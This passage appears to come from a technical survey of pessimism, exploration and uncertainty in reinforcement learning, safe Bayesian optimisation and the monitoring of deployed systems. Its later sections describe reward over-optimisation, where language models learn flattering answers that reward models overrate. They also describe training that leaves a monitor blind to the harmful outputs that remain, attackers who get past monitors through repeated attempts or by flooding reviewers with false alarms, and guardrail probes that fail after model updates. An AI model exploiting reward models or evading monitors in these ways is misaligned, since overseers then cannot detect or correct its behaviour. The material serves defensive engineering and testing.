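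Ni and colleagues built this into a method called NEUBAY. It trains 100 dynamics models and uses a single one throughout each rollout. It does not penalise uncertainty, and uses it only to end a rollout when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Rollouts have no fixed limit shorter than the task, and often last 64 to 512 steps.

Long rollouts reduce overestimation because they rely less on the estimated value at the end. After H steps, that value is multiplied by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 at the end adds 95 to the starting estimate after 5 steps, 53 after 64 and 0.6 after 512. The dynamics model's errors grow over the same steps, so long rollouts help only if its predicted rewards stay accurate. Ni and colleagues rescale the models' internal features at each step, a technique called layer normalisation, to stop the predictions from diverging.

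Without a penalty, stopping earlier worsened results. When Ni and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold to the 90th percentile of uncertainty in the data, the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Across all the tests, performance fell almost to zero on 16 datasets, with severe overestimation.

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. On each of the four groups of tasks, however, the best model-based method that uses pessimism had a higher average. The gap was small on the 12 D4RL datasets (80.1 against 83.6) and large on six maze tasks (28.8 against 64.9). The results depended on the data:

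| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderately varied | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, little variety | 15 | 3 |

Pessimism is therefore the better choice when the data come from a competent controller that behaved in much the same way each time, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. NEUBAY suits poor or moderately varied data, if the agent can safely try things and adapt after deployment.

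Datasets of the same quality do not always favour the same method. When Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY, the score on one hopping dataset rose from 54.2 to 105.8. On the maze tasks, which have little variety, penalties worsened the results. The best λ also differed between datasets, and a large λ hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets.

Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset by testing agents in the real environment, as is common in this field. An engineer with only a fixed dataset could not do this, so both NEUBAY and the competing methods would probably do worse in practice.

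### Over-optimisation in language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict these choices, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score highly. The reward model is most reliable on answers like those that people compared. As training moves the language model's answers away from these, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

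In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against the smaller ones, and used the large one to measure the true score. They expressed the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true score followed

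true score = d · (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which takes about 148 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives d = 3 and a true score of only 0.75. For reinforcement learning, the curve had a similar form, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises the average of

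score(y) − λ · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y and π₀(y) is the starting model's. The best policy under this rule makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · exp(score(y)/λ). Suppose the starting model gives a sound answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 3. Training raises the share of flattering answers to 86% with λ = 0.5, 45% with λ = 1 and 15% with λ = 4.

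This penalty measures drift, not the reward model's uncertainty, so it would penalise the second answer just as much if that answer were really better. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble can show where the reward model is unsure. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models and tested two cautious ways to combine their scores. One uses the lowest score, and the other uses the average minus λ times the variance. Suppose one answer gets 2 from every model, and another gets 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0. The second has the higher average (2.6), but its lowest score is 0, and with λ = 0.5 its penalised score is 0.88. Both rules therefore choose the first answer.

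Coste and colleagues used a setup like Gao's, with a larger model as the judge, and made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. When they chose the best of many answers, the cautious scores almost eliminated over-optimisation. With reinforcement learning, the scores alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small drift penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

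Shared errors are a weakness here too. If all five reward models give two extra points to any answer written as a list, the variance does not change and the language model learns to write lists. Eisenstein and colleagues found this kind of failure in 2023. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But the members still made similar mistakes, which the language models learned to exploit.

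### Penalties that depend on the reward model's uncertainty

A single drift penalty is too strict where the reward model is reliable and too loose where it is not. In 2024, Banerjee and Gopalan proposed weighting the limit on drift by the variance of the reward estimates, so the language model can move further where an ensemble's estimates agree. They proved that this is less risky than ordinary training under their assumptions about the reward errors.

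Dai and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each next token is in the reward model's training data, and lower the estimated value of continuations that those data do not support. Supported continuations keep their value, even if the starting model rarely produced them. The method is therefore closer to offline reinforcement learning than to a general drift penalty. Like a density model, however, it can miss errors on text that resembles the training data.

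Xu and colleagues (2025) instead put the pessimism into the reward model by fine-tuning it to give cautious scores. They then trained a language model to write summaries, with no drift penalty. The language model moved far from the original data and still wrote good summaries, which suggests that drift does little harm when the reward model does not overrate unfamiliar answers. They tested this on only one summarisation dataset.

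Pessimism can also help without further training. Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that choosing the highest-scoring of n answers can eventually give worse results as n grows because, as with the ten untried actions, a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. Their alternative limits how strongly the system favours high-scoring answers, so that generating more answers does not make the result worse.

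## Raising and lowering exploration

Penalising unfamiliar actions makes sense when an agent has to learn from fixed data. An agent that can safely collect new data often does better with a bonus for uncertainty, because trying an unfamiliar action shows how good it is.

### One interval, two signs

Suppose a warehouse robot has two ways to grip a parcel. The familiar grip has worked in 120 of 200 attempts and a new grip in 10 of 20. A standard confidence interval for each success rate is

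observed rate ± √(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of attempts with that grip, K is the number of grips and δ sets the permitted chance of error. With δ = 0.05, the intervals are:

| Grip | Observed rate | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| New | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A pessimistic rule subtracts the uncertainty from each grip's estimate and picks the grip with the highest result, which is the familiar one. An optimistic rule is the same except that it adds the uncertainty, so it picks the new grip.

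If the new grip works half the time, the optimistic robot will try it at most about 165 more times, losing about 16 successful grips. If it works 75% of the time, the robot gains 15 successes per 100 parcels from then on. The pessimistic robot never learns how well the new grip works. With only ten parcels left, however, the optimistic robot would have little time to use what it learns.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, compare optimism and pessimism for a learner that starts with recorded data and then acts. If the data cover the options unevenly, pessimism has better worst-case guarantees over a short run, while optimism has better ones over a long run. If the data cover the options evenly, optimism is at least as good over a run of any length.

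Their method, OTO, switches between the rules according to an exploration budget. It sets a benchmark slightly below the reward the pessimistic choice guarantees, for example 0.45. Each use of the familiar grip adds 0.05 to the budget, and each use of the new one subtracts 0.25, because its lower end is 0.20. The robot can therefore use the new grip for about one parcel in six, or more often if that lower end rises. Sentenac and colleagues prove that OTO does nearly as well as the better of the two rules, no matter when the run ends.

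### Exploring in the world but not in the model

When an agent learns a model of its environment, trying an uncertain action for real produces data that can correct the model, while a rollout only repeats the model's prediction. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds uncertainty to an action's score in the real environment and subtracts it in rollouts.

In both cases, the planner considers several candidate actions, usually five, and simulates about five steps after each. It gives each candidate the score

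total predicted reward + k · total uncertainty

where the uncertainty is the variance between the predictions of an ensemble. In the tests without camera images, k was +1 in the real environment and −2 in rollouts. If action A has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and action B has 9 and 3, the agent chooses B in the real environment (12 against 11) and A in a rollout (8 against 3).

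Wang and colleagues added this planner to two existing methods. Average performance rose by 16.9% on eight simulated control tasks, by 32.8% on four more complex ones and by 9.6% on eight tasks with camera images. The agents also needed less real experience. On one walking task, they reached a score of 700 after about 60,000 steps instead of 100,000.

Wang and colleagues tested exploration and caution separately and together on four tasks. Exploration alone helped more than caution alone, and the combination did best. In one task where rewards were rare, a cautious agent failed to learn in one of its runs. The combination takes more computation because it simulates five steps for each of five candidates, or 25 steps in all, before each action.

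### Noise that looks like something to learn

An exploration bonus can draw an agent towards randomness it can never learn to predict. Suppose a robot receives a bonus equal to its squared prediction error and finds a screen of static whose brightness has a standard deviation of 5. Even the best possible prediction has an average squared error of 25, so the bonus never fades and the robot may keep watching.

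A bonus for ensemble disagreement, like COPlanner's, is less vulnerable to this. If each member estimates the average brightness from its own n readings, the variance between their estimates is 25/n, which is 0.25 after 100 readings and 0.025 after 1,000. The disagreement fades because the members learn the average, even though none can predict the next reading. It can take a long time to fade when the noise is complicated, because each member may fit different random patterns in its data.

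### Correcting a policy only where it is unsure

If a robot already has a fairly good policy, exploring everywhere can ruin what works. Residual reinforcement learning keeps the existing policy and trains a small second policy to add corrections to its actions. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning With Uncertainty Estimation*, apply corrections only where the existing policy's uncertainty is at or above a threshold:

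τ = U · exp(−step / decay rate)

The uncertainty signal is either the distance to the nearest training state or the variance of an ensemble. With U = 1 and a decay rate of 400,000, corrections in a state with an uncertainty of 0.5 begin after about 277,000 steps. The threshold approaches zero, so the second policy can eventually correct every action, and the signal only determines where the robot explores first.

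In simulated tasks such as lifting a block or moving a can, the method outperformed the alternatives in most tests and did about as well as the best one in another. Performance usually dipped at first, while the second policy explored. In one test with camera images, ordinary residual learning fell to 0% success before recovering, but the version with an ensemble avoided this early dip.

A constant threshold kept the robot close to the original policy's performance, because the second policy could never correct actions whose uncertainty fell below it. The method also struggles when the original policy is confident but wrong. On two kitchen tasks, the training data included random play, so a state could appear in the data even though the action recorded there was useless. Measuring uncertainty by distance to the data did not improve on the original policy in these tasks, but measuring it by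 ensemble variance did.

### Safe exploration

The robots in these tests could fail while learning, which is acceptable in a simulator. Safe exploration is for machines that should not fail even during training. It allows only behavior that the evidence so far shows to be safe, so the permitted region grows as the confidence intervals narrow.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this for machines with a few adjustable settings. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to several safety limits. Suppose engineers want to tune a drone's gain, which is how strongly it corrects errors in its position. Each test flight measures the drone's performance and its safety margin, the distance to spare between the drone and a wall. The algorithm works as follows:

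1. Fit a Gaussian process to the flights so far. This gives every gain one interval for its performance and another for its margin.
2. Extend the safe region. A new gain counts as safe if, for some gain already in the region, the lower end of the margin minus L times the distance between the two gains is at least zero. L, the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the margin can change.
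3. List the safe gains that might be best, meaning that the upper end of their performance interval is no lower than the highest lower end.
4. List the safe gains that might enlarge the region, meaning that a margin at the upper end of their interval would make at least one more gain safe.
5. Fly with the gain on either list that has the widest interval, then start again.

If the confidence interval for the margin at a gain of 1.0 has a lower end of 0.6 metres, and the margin changes by at most L = 2 metres per unit of gain, all gains from 0.7 to 1.3 are safe. If a flight at 1.3 then shows a margin of at least 0.4 metres, the safe range extends to 1.5. SafeOpt uses the lower end of each interval to decide which gains are safe to try, and the upper end to decide which of those are worth trying.

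Berkenkamp and colleagues used the method to tune two gains on a real quadrotor. The search range included settings that would have crashed it, but none of the 30 test flights broke the safety limit.

Engineers must know in advance at least one safe setting, the value of L, the size of the measurement noise, and a limit on how complicated the unknown functions are. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that nobody can currently derive the limit on complexity from ordinary engineering knowledge. Without that limit, the calculation of the interval widths is not valid.

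Most implementations use intervals of a fixed number of standard deviations. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with intervals of two standard deviations, and it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of the runs. The quadrotor flights also used two standard deviations, so the safety proof does not cover them.

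Fiedler and colleagues propose a version that uses only L and a limit on the noise to determine which gains are safe. If the margin measured in a flight is 0.7 metres and the noise is at most 0.1, the true margin is at least 0.6, so gains within 0.3 of the one used are safe. The Gaussian process only helps choose among the safe gains, so its errors cannot make an unsafe gain look safe, although an error in L still can.

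*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead adjusts the width of the intervals during the search. In its tests, SafeOpt had violations despite a target of zero, while the new method met every target. Allowing more violations led to better settings, because the search spent less time in its most cautious mode.

### A safe region that stops growing

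SafeOpt can find the best setting only in the region it can reach by safe steps. If gains between 1.6 and 1.8 would crash a drone, a search that starts below 1.6 never reaches a gain of 2.0, even if that gain is safe and performs better.

Setting L too high can also stop the search. If engineers set L to 20 instead of 2, a margin of 0.6 metres shows only that gains within 0.03 of the tested one are safe. If the gain can change only in steps of 0.1, the safe region never grows. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) describes this problem for machines with on-off settings. Its method caps the estimate of L at the largest safety margin among recent tests, so that at least one tested setting always has neighbours that count as safe. The cap keeps the search moving but is not evidence that those neighbours really are safe.

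The region can also stop growing because of how the algorithm chooses its tests. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that an algorithm that looks only for the best setting inside the current region may stop testing the region's edge, even if a better setting lies beyond it. Looking only for new safe settings wastes tests on the edge after the region can no longer grow. The paper's method combines both aims.

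Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, extend safe exploration to tasks with many steps. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a safe but mediocre policy and a limit on the total cost of unsafe behaviour. The learning policy may take an action only if

cost so far + predicted cost of the action and then following the safe policy + penalty for uncertainty < limit

The safe policy takes over when the cost so far, the predicted cost and an uncertainty penalty add up to more than a set limit. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted cost is 3. With an uncertainty penalty of 4, the total is 11, so the safe policy takes over. If more data reduce the penalty to 2, the total is 9 and the learning policy may continue.

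SOOPER also gives the learning policy a bonus for uncertain actions, so that it collects data that allow more actions to pass the safety check. Uncertainty therefore makes an action less likely to pass that check but more attractive in planning. Simulated rollouts end whenever the safe policy would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of that policy's return as its reward, which encourages it to find safe behaviour with a higher return.

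SOOPER stayed within its cost limit in all five simulated tasks where the safe policy came from an inaccurate simulator. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid three tyres, it earned roughly twice the safe policy's reward and stayed within the limit throughout training. The limit applies to cost averaged over runs, so a single run can still exceed it. The proof assumes that the initial policy is safe and that the uncertainty estimates are reliable.

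### Exploration in language-model training

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes a language model more likely to repeat the steps that succeeded. Its attempts can become nearly identical before it finds better ones. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from such training, reports that no fixed bonus for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities worked. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus was too small, and the model's output became noise when it was too large. Values in between were unstable because the pressure towards collapse changes during training.

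*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that the problem is worse for long answers. An entropy bonus raises the probability of many irrelevant tokens. If these have a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, a 100-token answer has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, while a 3,000-token answer has about a 95% chance. Entropy also counts differences in wording alone, so the bonus can reward variation that teaches the model nothing.

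Several methods adjust exploration during training. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) keeps entropy close to a chosen curve by rejecting some sampled answers. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) rescales the updates that raise entropy and those that lower it, so that neither dominates.

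Other methods target exploration at particular points in an answer. *PAEC* (2026) penalises low entropy only where the model makes an important decision. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) reinforces uncertain choices more strongly when they lead to a right answer, and aims to preserve alternative lines of reasoning. It reports higher average accuracy than earlier exploration methods, and its models could solve a larger share of the problems.

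Exploration can also depend on the difficulty of the problem. In Li, Yuan and colleagues' *Know When to Explore* (2025), the model attempts each problem 16 times. If it fails more than 40% of the time, training rewards less certain answers, and if it fails less often, training rewards more certain ones. A problem with 4 right answers out of 16 therefore calls for exploration, and one with 12 does not. (The printed formula for certainty has the wrong sign, since it gives higher values to less probable answers.)

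A toy problem in which an agent had to find a distant peak in the reward shows why the exploration term should change sign. When the peak was narrow, a bonus for varied actions led to a final reward of 0.097, compared with 0.041 for a penalty on variety. When the peak was wide and easy to find, the penalty did better, with a final reward of 0.949 compared with 0.755 for the bonus.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised accuracy over GRPO, a standard training method, by 2.9 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 1.3 points on the 2025 AIME. Each test has 30 problems, so each gain is less than one extra problem. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explores more on hard problems, but adds a mechanism that stops entropy from growing too far. It reports a relative improvement of 37.9% over GRPO on Geometry3K, a set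 of geometry problems.

More exploration does not always help when the failure rate is high. If the answer key is wrong, the model may fail all 16 attempts however well it reasons. All the attempts then earn the same reward for correctness, so their total rewards differ only by the bonus for being less certain. Training would keep pushing the model towards more varied answers to a problem it can't learn from.

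## Failures of the whole control loop

A risk signal, a threshold and a fallback can each pass separate tests and still fail when they run together. The controller's decisions affect which situations the system encounters, what it can learn and how people behave towards it. A later update to the base model can also make the calibration invalid.

### A controller that changes its own data

Suppose an engineer records how pedestrians walk near a self-driving car and uses the recordings to calibrate the car's safety margin. With this margin, the car keeps a greater distance, so pedestrians start crossing in front of it more often. The recordings no longer describe how pedestrians behave, so the conformal guarantee no longer applies.

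Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, studied this problem with simulated vehicles that had to cross each other's paths. Each vehicle predicted the others' movements and planned around them. Binny and Dixit search for a stable margin as follows:

1. Drive with the current margin and record what happens.
2. Calculate the margin that would cover the prediction errors in the required share of recordings.
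3. Move the margin part of the way there: new margin = (1 − γ) · old margin + γ · calculated margin.
4. Repeat until the margin hardly changes.

The goal is a fixed point, a margin that produces data from which the same margin is calculated. Binny and Dixit prove that the search converges if any change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next calculated one. For example, suppose the margin calculated from driving with margin q is 2 − 0.5q metres. If each new margin is adopted in full (γ = 1), the margin goes from 0 to 2, 1, 1.5 and 1.25, and settles at 1.33. If the calculated margin is instead 2 − 1.5q metres, or zero when that is negative, the margin alternates between 0 and 2 forever. Moving only halfway to the calculated margin each time (γ = 0.5) makes it settle at 0.8.

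In the table, a miss means a vehicle's true position was outside the predicted region. The target was at most 15% misses with two vehicles and 10% with three.

| Vehicles | Calibration | Misses | Collisions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two | Repeated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two | Repeated, with retrained predictor | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three | Once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
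| Three | Repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three | Repeated, with retrained predictor | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating the margin only once made it too large with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, all using margins, it made the margin far too small, so an engineer cannot assume the error will be on the safe side. Without retraining, the search with three vehicles met its stopping rule after four rounds, but the margins started to change again when Binny and Dixit let it continue.

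The guarantee applies only at the fixed point, and the first round, which had no margin, led to collisions in over 40% of the two-vehicle runs. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a guarantee at every update. The method starts with a margin known to be large enough. Before each change of plan, it adds an allowance for how strongly other people could react to the change. For example, if the margin based on current data is 1.2 metres, and pedestrians shift by at most 0.5 metres for each metre per second of extra speed, a plan to drive 0.6 metres per second faster needs a margin of 1.5 metres. It is difficult to find a reliable limit on how people react. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams of robots and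 treats each mission as one example, because robots on the same mission tend to make related errors.

A simpler correction is enough if the new policy changes only how often each situation occurs, not what follows from it. Engineers can weight each calibration example by how much more common its situation has become. If large movements rise from 20% of the data to 80%, each large movement gets a weight of 4 and each small one a weight of 0.25. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this on 192 recorded steps of a real robot arm. When they shifted the mix strongly towards large movements, 90% prediction sets contained the true outcome only 55.0% of the time. Weights estimated by a classifier raised this to 90.9%, but 500 weighted examples carried only as much information as 73 unweighted ones. The shift in this test depended on a single known quantity, and *Conformal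 Policy Control* (2026) points out that such weights are hard to calculate when the data have many dimensions.

### Certifying the switched system

Engineers can avoid modelling the shift by testing the finished system on the situations it creates. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, simulated a car that had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. The normal controller ignored both vehicles. A learned safety policy took over when a neural network's estimate of the safety margin, minus a conformal correction, fell to zero.

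Tabbara and colleagues had collected the data for this correction under a different switching rule, so the correction gave no guarantee for the final system. They fixed the new rule, ran the complete system from N fresh starting states and counted the k runs that failed. A Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution then describes the uncertainty about the chance that a new run stays safe. Its 5th percentile is the same Clopper–Pearson bound used to certify an abstention threshold, expressed as a success rate.

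One of the systems tested failed in 2 of 50 runs, or 4%. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could be as high as 12%. If it had failed at the same 4% rate over 1,000 runs, that upper limit would be 5.2%. The result holds only for this switching rule and for starting states and traffic like those in the test. If the engineer changes the rule after seeing the results, the system needs new runs.

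In these tests, a more cautious switch was also sometimes more dangerous. At the same setting, the safety network with the largest correction had accidents in 22% of runs, compared with 2% for the best network and 46% for the normal controller alone. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that early switching put the safety policy in states it had rarely met in training. However, that network also overestimated safety the most, so the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

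### Shared failure of monitor and model

Suppose a base model gets 1% of dangerous inputs wrong and its monitor misses 1% of them. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of dangerous inputs. In general, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the separate failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures.

| Correlation ρ | Joint failure rate | Failures per million dangerous inputs |
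|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.060% | 595 |
| 0.25 | 0.258% | 2,575 |
| 1 | 1.000% | 10,000 |

If two components each fail 1% of the time, even a correlation of 0.05 between their failures makes joint failures six times as common as they would be if the failures were independent. A shared camera could easily cause a higher correlation. If mud on the lens accounts for half of each component's failures, the joint rate is at least 0.5%.

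In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pairs of language models judged whether claims were true, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.25. These models erred far more often than 1% of the time, so the table's third row is only an illustration. Using probes to read the models' internal activity reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the models' errors. When one probe made a mistake, a less accurate probe on another model disagreed only about 40% of the time.

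Using models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. A model used as a judge marked the mistakes it shared with other models as correct, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

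An engineer can find some shared errors without labels by asking both models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses the error if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then as consistent as correct answers would be.

The best remedy is a monitor with a separate source of information, such as a radar that checks a camera. Engineers also need to measure directly how often the monitor and the component it checks fail together. Showing that this happens on fewer than 0.01% of dangerous inputs takes about 30,000 such inputs without a joint failure, roughly 100 times as many as showing that one component fails on fewer than 1%.

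### When fallback stops the learner from learning

A fallback can keep a model permanently uncertain. Suppose a car's learned controller has an uncertainty of 1/√n after it has driven n times on wet roads, and a backup takes over whenever the uncertainty is above 0.2. After 9 wet drives the uncertainty is 0.33, so the backup handles every later one. The learned controller therefore never reaches the 25 wet drives it needs to bring its uncertainty down to 0.2.

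Whether this happens depends on which decisions produce feedback. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) distinguishes systems that receive the right answer only when they predict from systems that receive it only when they abstain. A bank that uses a model to approve loans is the first type, because it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If it rejects every unfamiliar applicant, it gets no repayment data to learn from about applicants like them.

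If a hospital gets labels only from radiologists, deferring a scan produces a label, but nobody checks the scans that the model classifies with confidence, so its confident errors go uncorrected. The labels can also arrive late. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), each deferred case joins a queue for the expert, and the system receives the label only after the expert has handled the case. Deferring more cases produces more labels but can make each one take longer.

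The hospital can fix this the same way as a cascade, by checking a random sample of the confident cases. Engineers can let the car's learned controller keep driving on a small share of wet roads, as long as a separate monitor confirms that the backup could still recover. If it drives on 10% of wet journeys, it will get its 16 missing drives after about 160 of them. Recording what the learned controller would have done while the backup drives is safer, but doesn't show what would have happened next.

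### Pressure on the monitor

A monitor's error rate on ordinary inputs can be misleading when someone is trying to get past it. If a monitor misses 1% of harmful requests and attempts succeed independently, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Training can create the same pressure unintentionally. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000, and the monitor catches 90 of them. If training removes every kind of answer that the monitor flags, only the 10 it misses remain. The monitor's detection rate on this model falls from 90% to zero, even though the monitor has not changed. Reward over-optimisation works in the same way.

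*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that a judge needs to be tested on answers optimised against it, even if it is accurate on a fixed benchmark.

Some people may want to force the controller to change mode, for example to slow a service down or to hide a real case among false alarms. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 cases a day and normally receive 40 real ones. If someone adds 200 harmless cases that trigger the monitor, and the reviewers choose at random from the 240, they will review only about 17 of the real ones that day.

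Engineers can limit how many attempts one account can make and how many alarms it can trigger. They can also keep some monitors out of training so that the model is not optimised against them, and watch for changes in overall traffic. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), an alarm based on such changes detected all ten simulated attack campaigns. However, attacks made up a median of 11.5% of traffic by the time they were detected, so a smaller campaign could go unnoticed.

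### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold can stop working when the base model improves. Suppose the risk scores of harmless requests are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of these requests. If an update adds 1 to every score, including those of harmful requests, the same threshold flags 9.2% of harmless requests. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed.

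Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a probe's false alarm rate changes when the language model it monitors is updated. They made 18 comparisons between older and newer versions of public models. In each, they fitted a probe to detect harmful prompts in the older version, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied both unchanged to the newer version. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe's AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

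The single drop in detection rate was the more dangerous failure. When the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. An operator who tracked only complaints about false alarms would have seen an improvement.

Some updates also damage a probe's ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did this in only about 2% of cases. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present, but in a different direction in the model's activations.

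After an update, engineers can rescore a stored set of harmless prompts and reset the threshold. In the nine comparisons in Shire and Kim's first group, this brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without new labels. Engineers still need labelled harmful examples to measure how many harmful prompts the probe detects. *Regime-Conditional Verification* recommends accepting an updated monitor only if its detection rate and false alarm rate both stay within preset limits.

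### Tests before deployment

Testing for these failures requires running the parts together, and some of the tests have to be repeated after every change.

| Failure | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The controller changes its data | Run the complete system, recalibrate on the new data and repeat for several rounds | The threshold keeps moving, or errors exceed the target |
| Monitor and model fail together | Count the dangerous inputs that both get wrong | The joint rate is far above the product of the separate rates |
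| Fallback stops learning | Simulate a long deployment and count new training examples in unfamiliar situations | The count stays near zero and the uncertainty does not fall |
| Pressure on the monitor | Let testers and an optimiser search for missed dangers and needless switches | Failures rise quickly with the number of attempts |
| Thresholds go out of date | Replay stored harmless and harmful inputs through the updated model | Either error rate leaves its permitted range |

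Engineers should also test the alarm for detecting later changes, by inserting a change into recorded data and measuring how long the alarm takes to detect it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes PITMonitor, which continuously checks whether a model's predicted probabilities still match the outcomes. It detected a gradually spreading change in 96.2% of trials, but took 1,919 observations on average. A hospital receiving 100 outcomes a day would wait about 19 days. PITMonitor can also miss a change that follows a long stable period, so the test should include changes both early and late in the recording.
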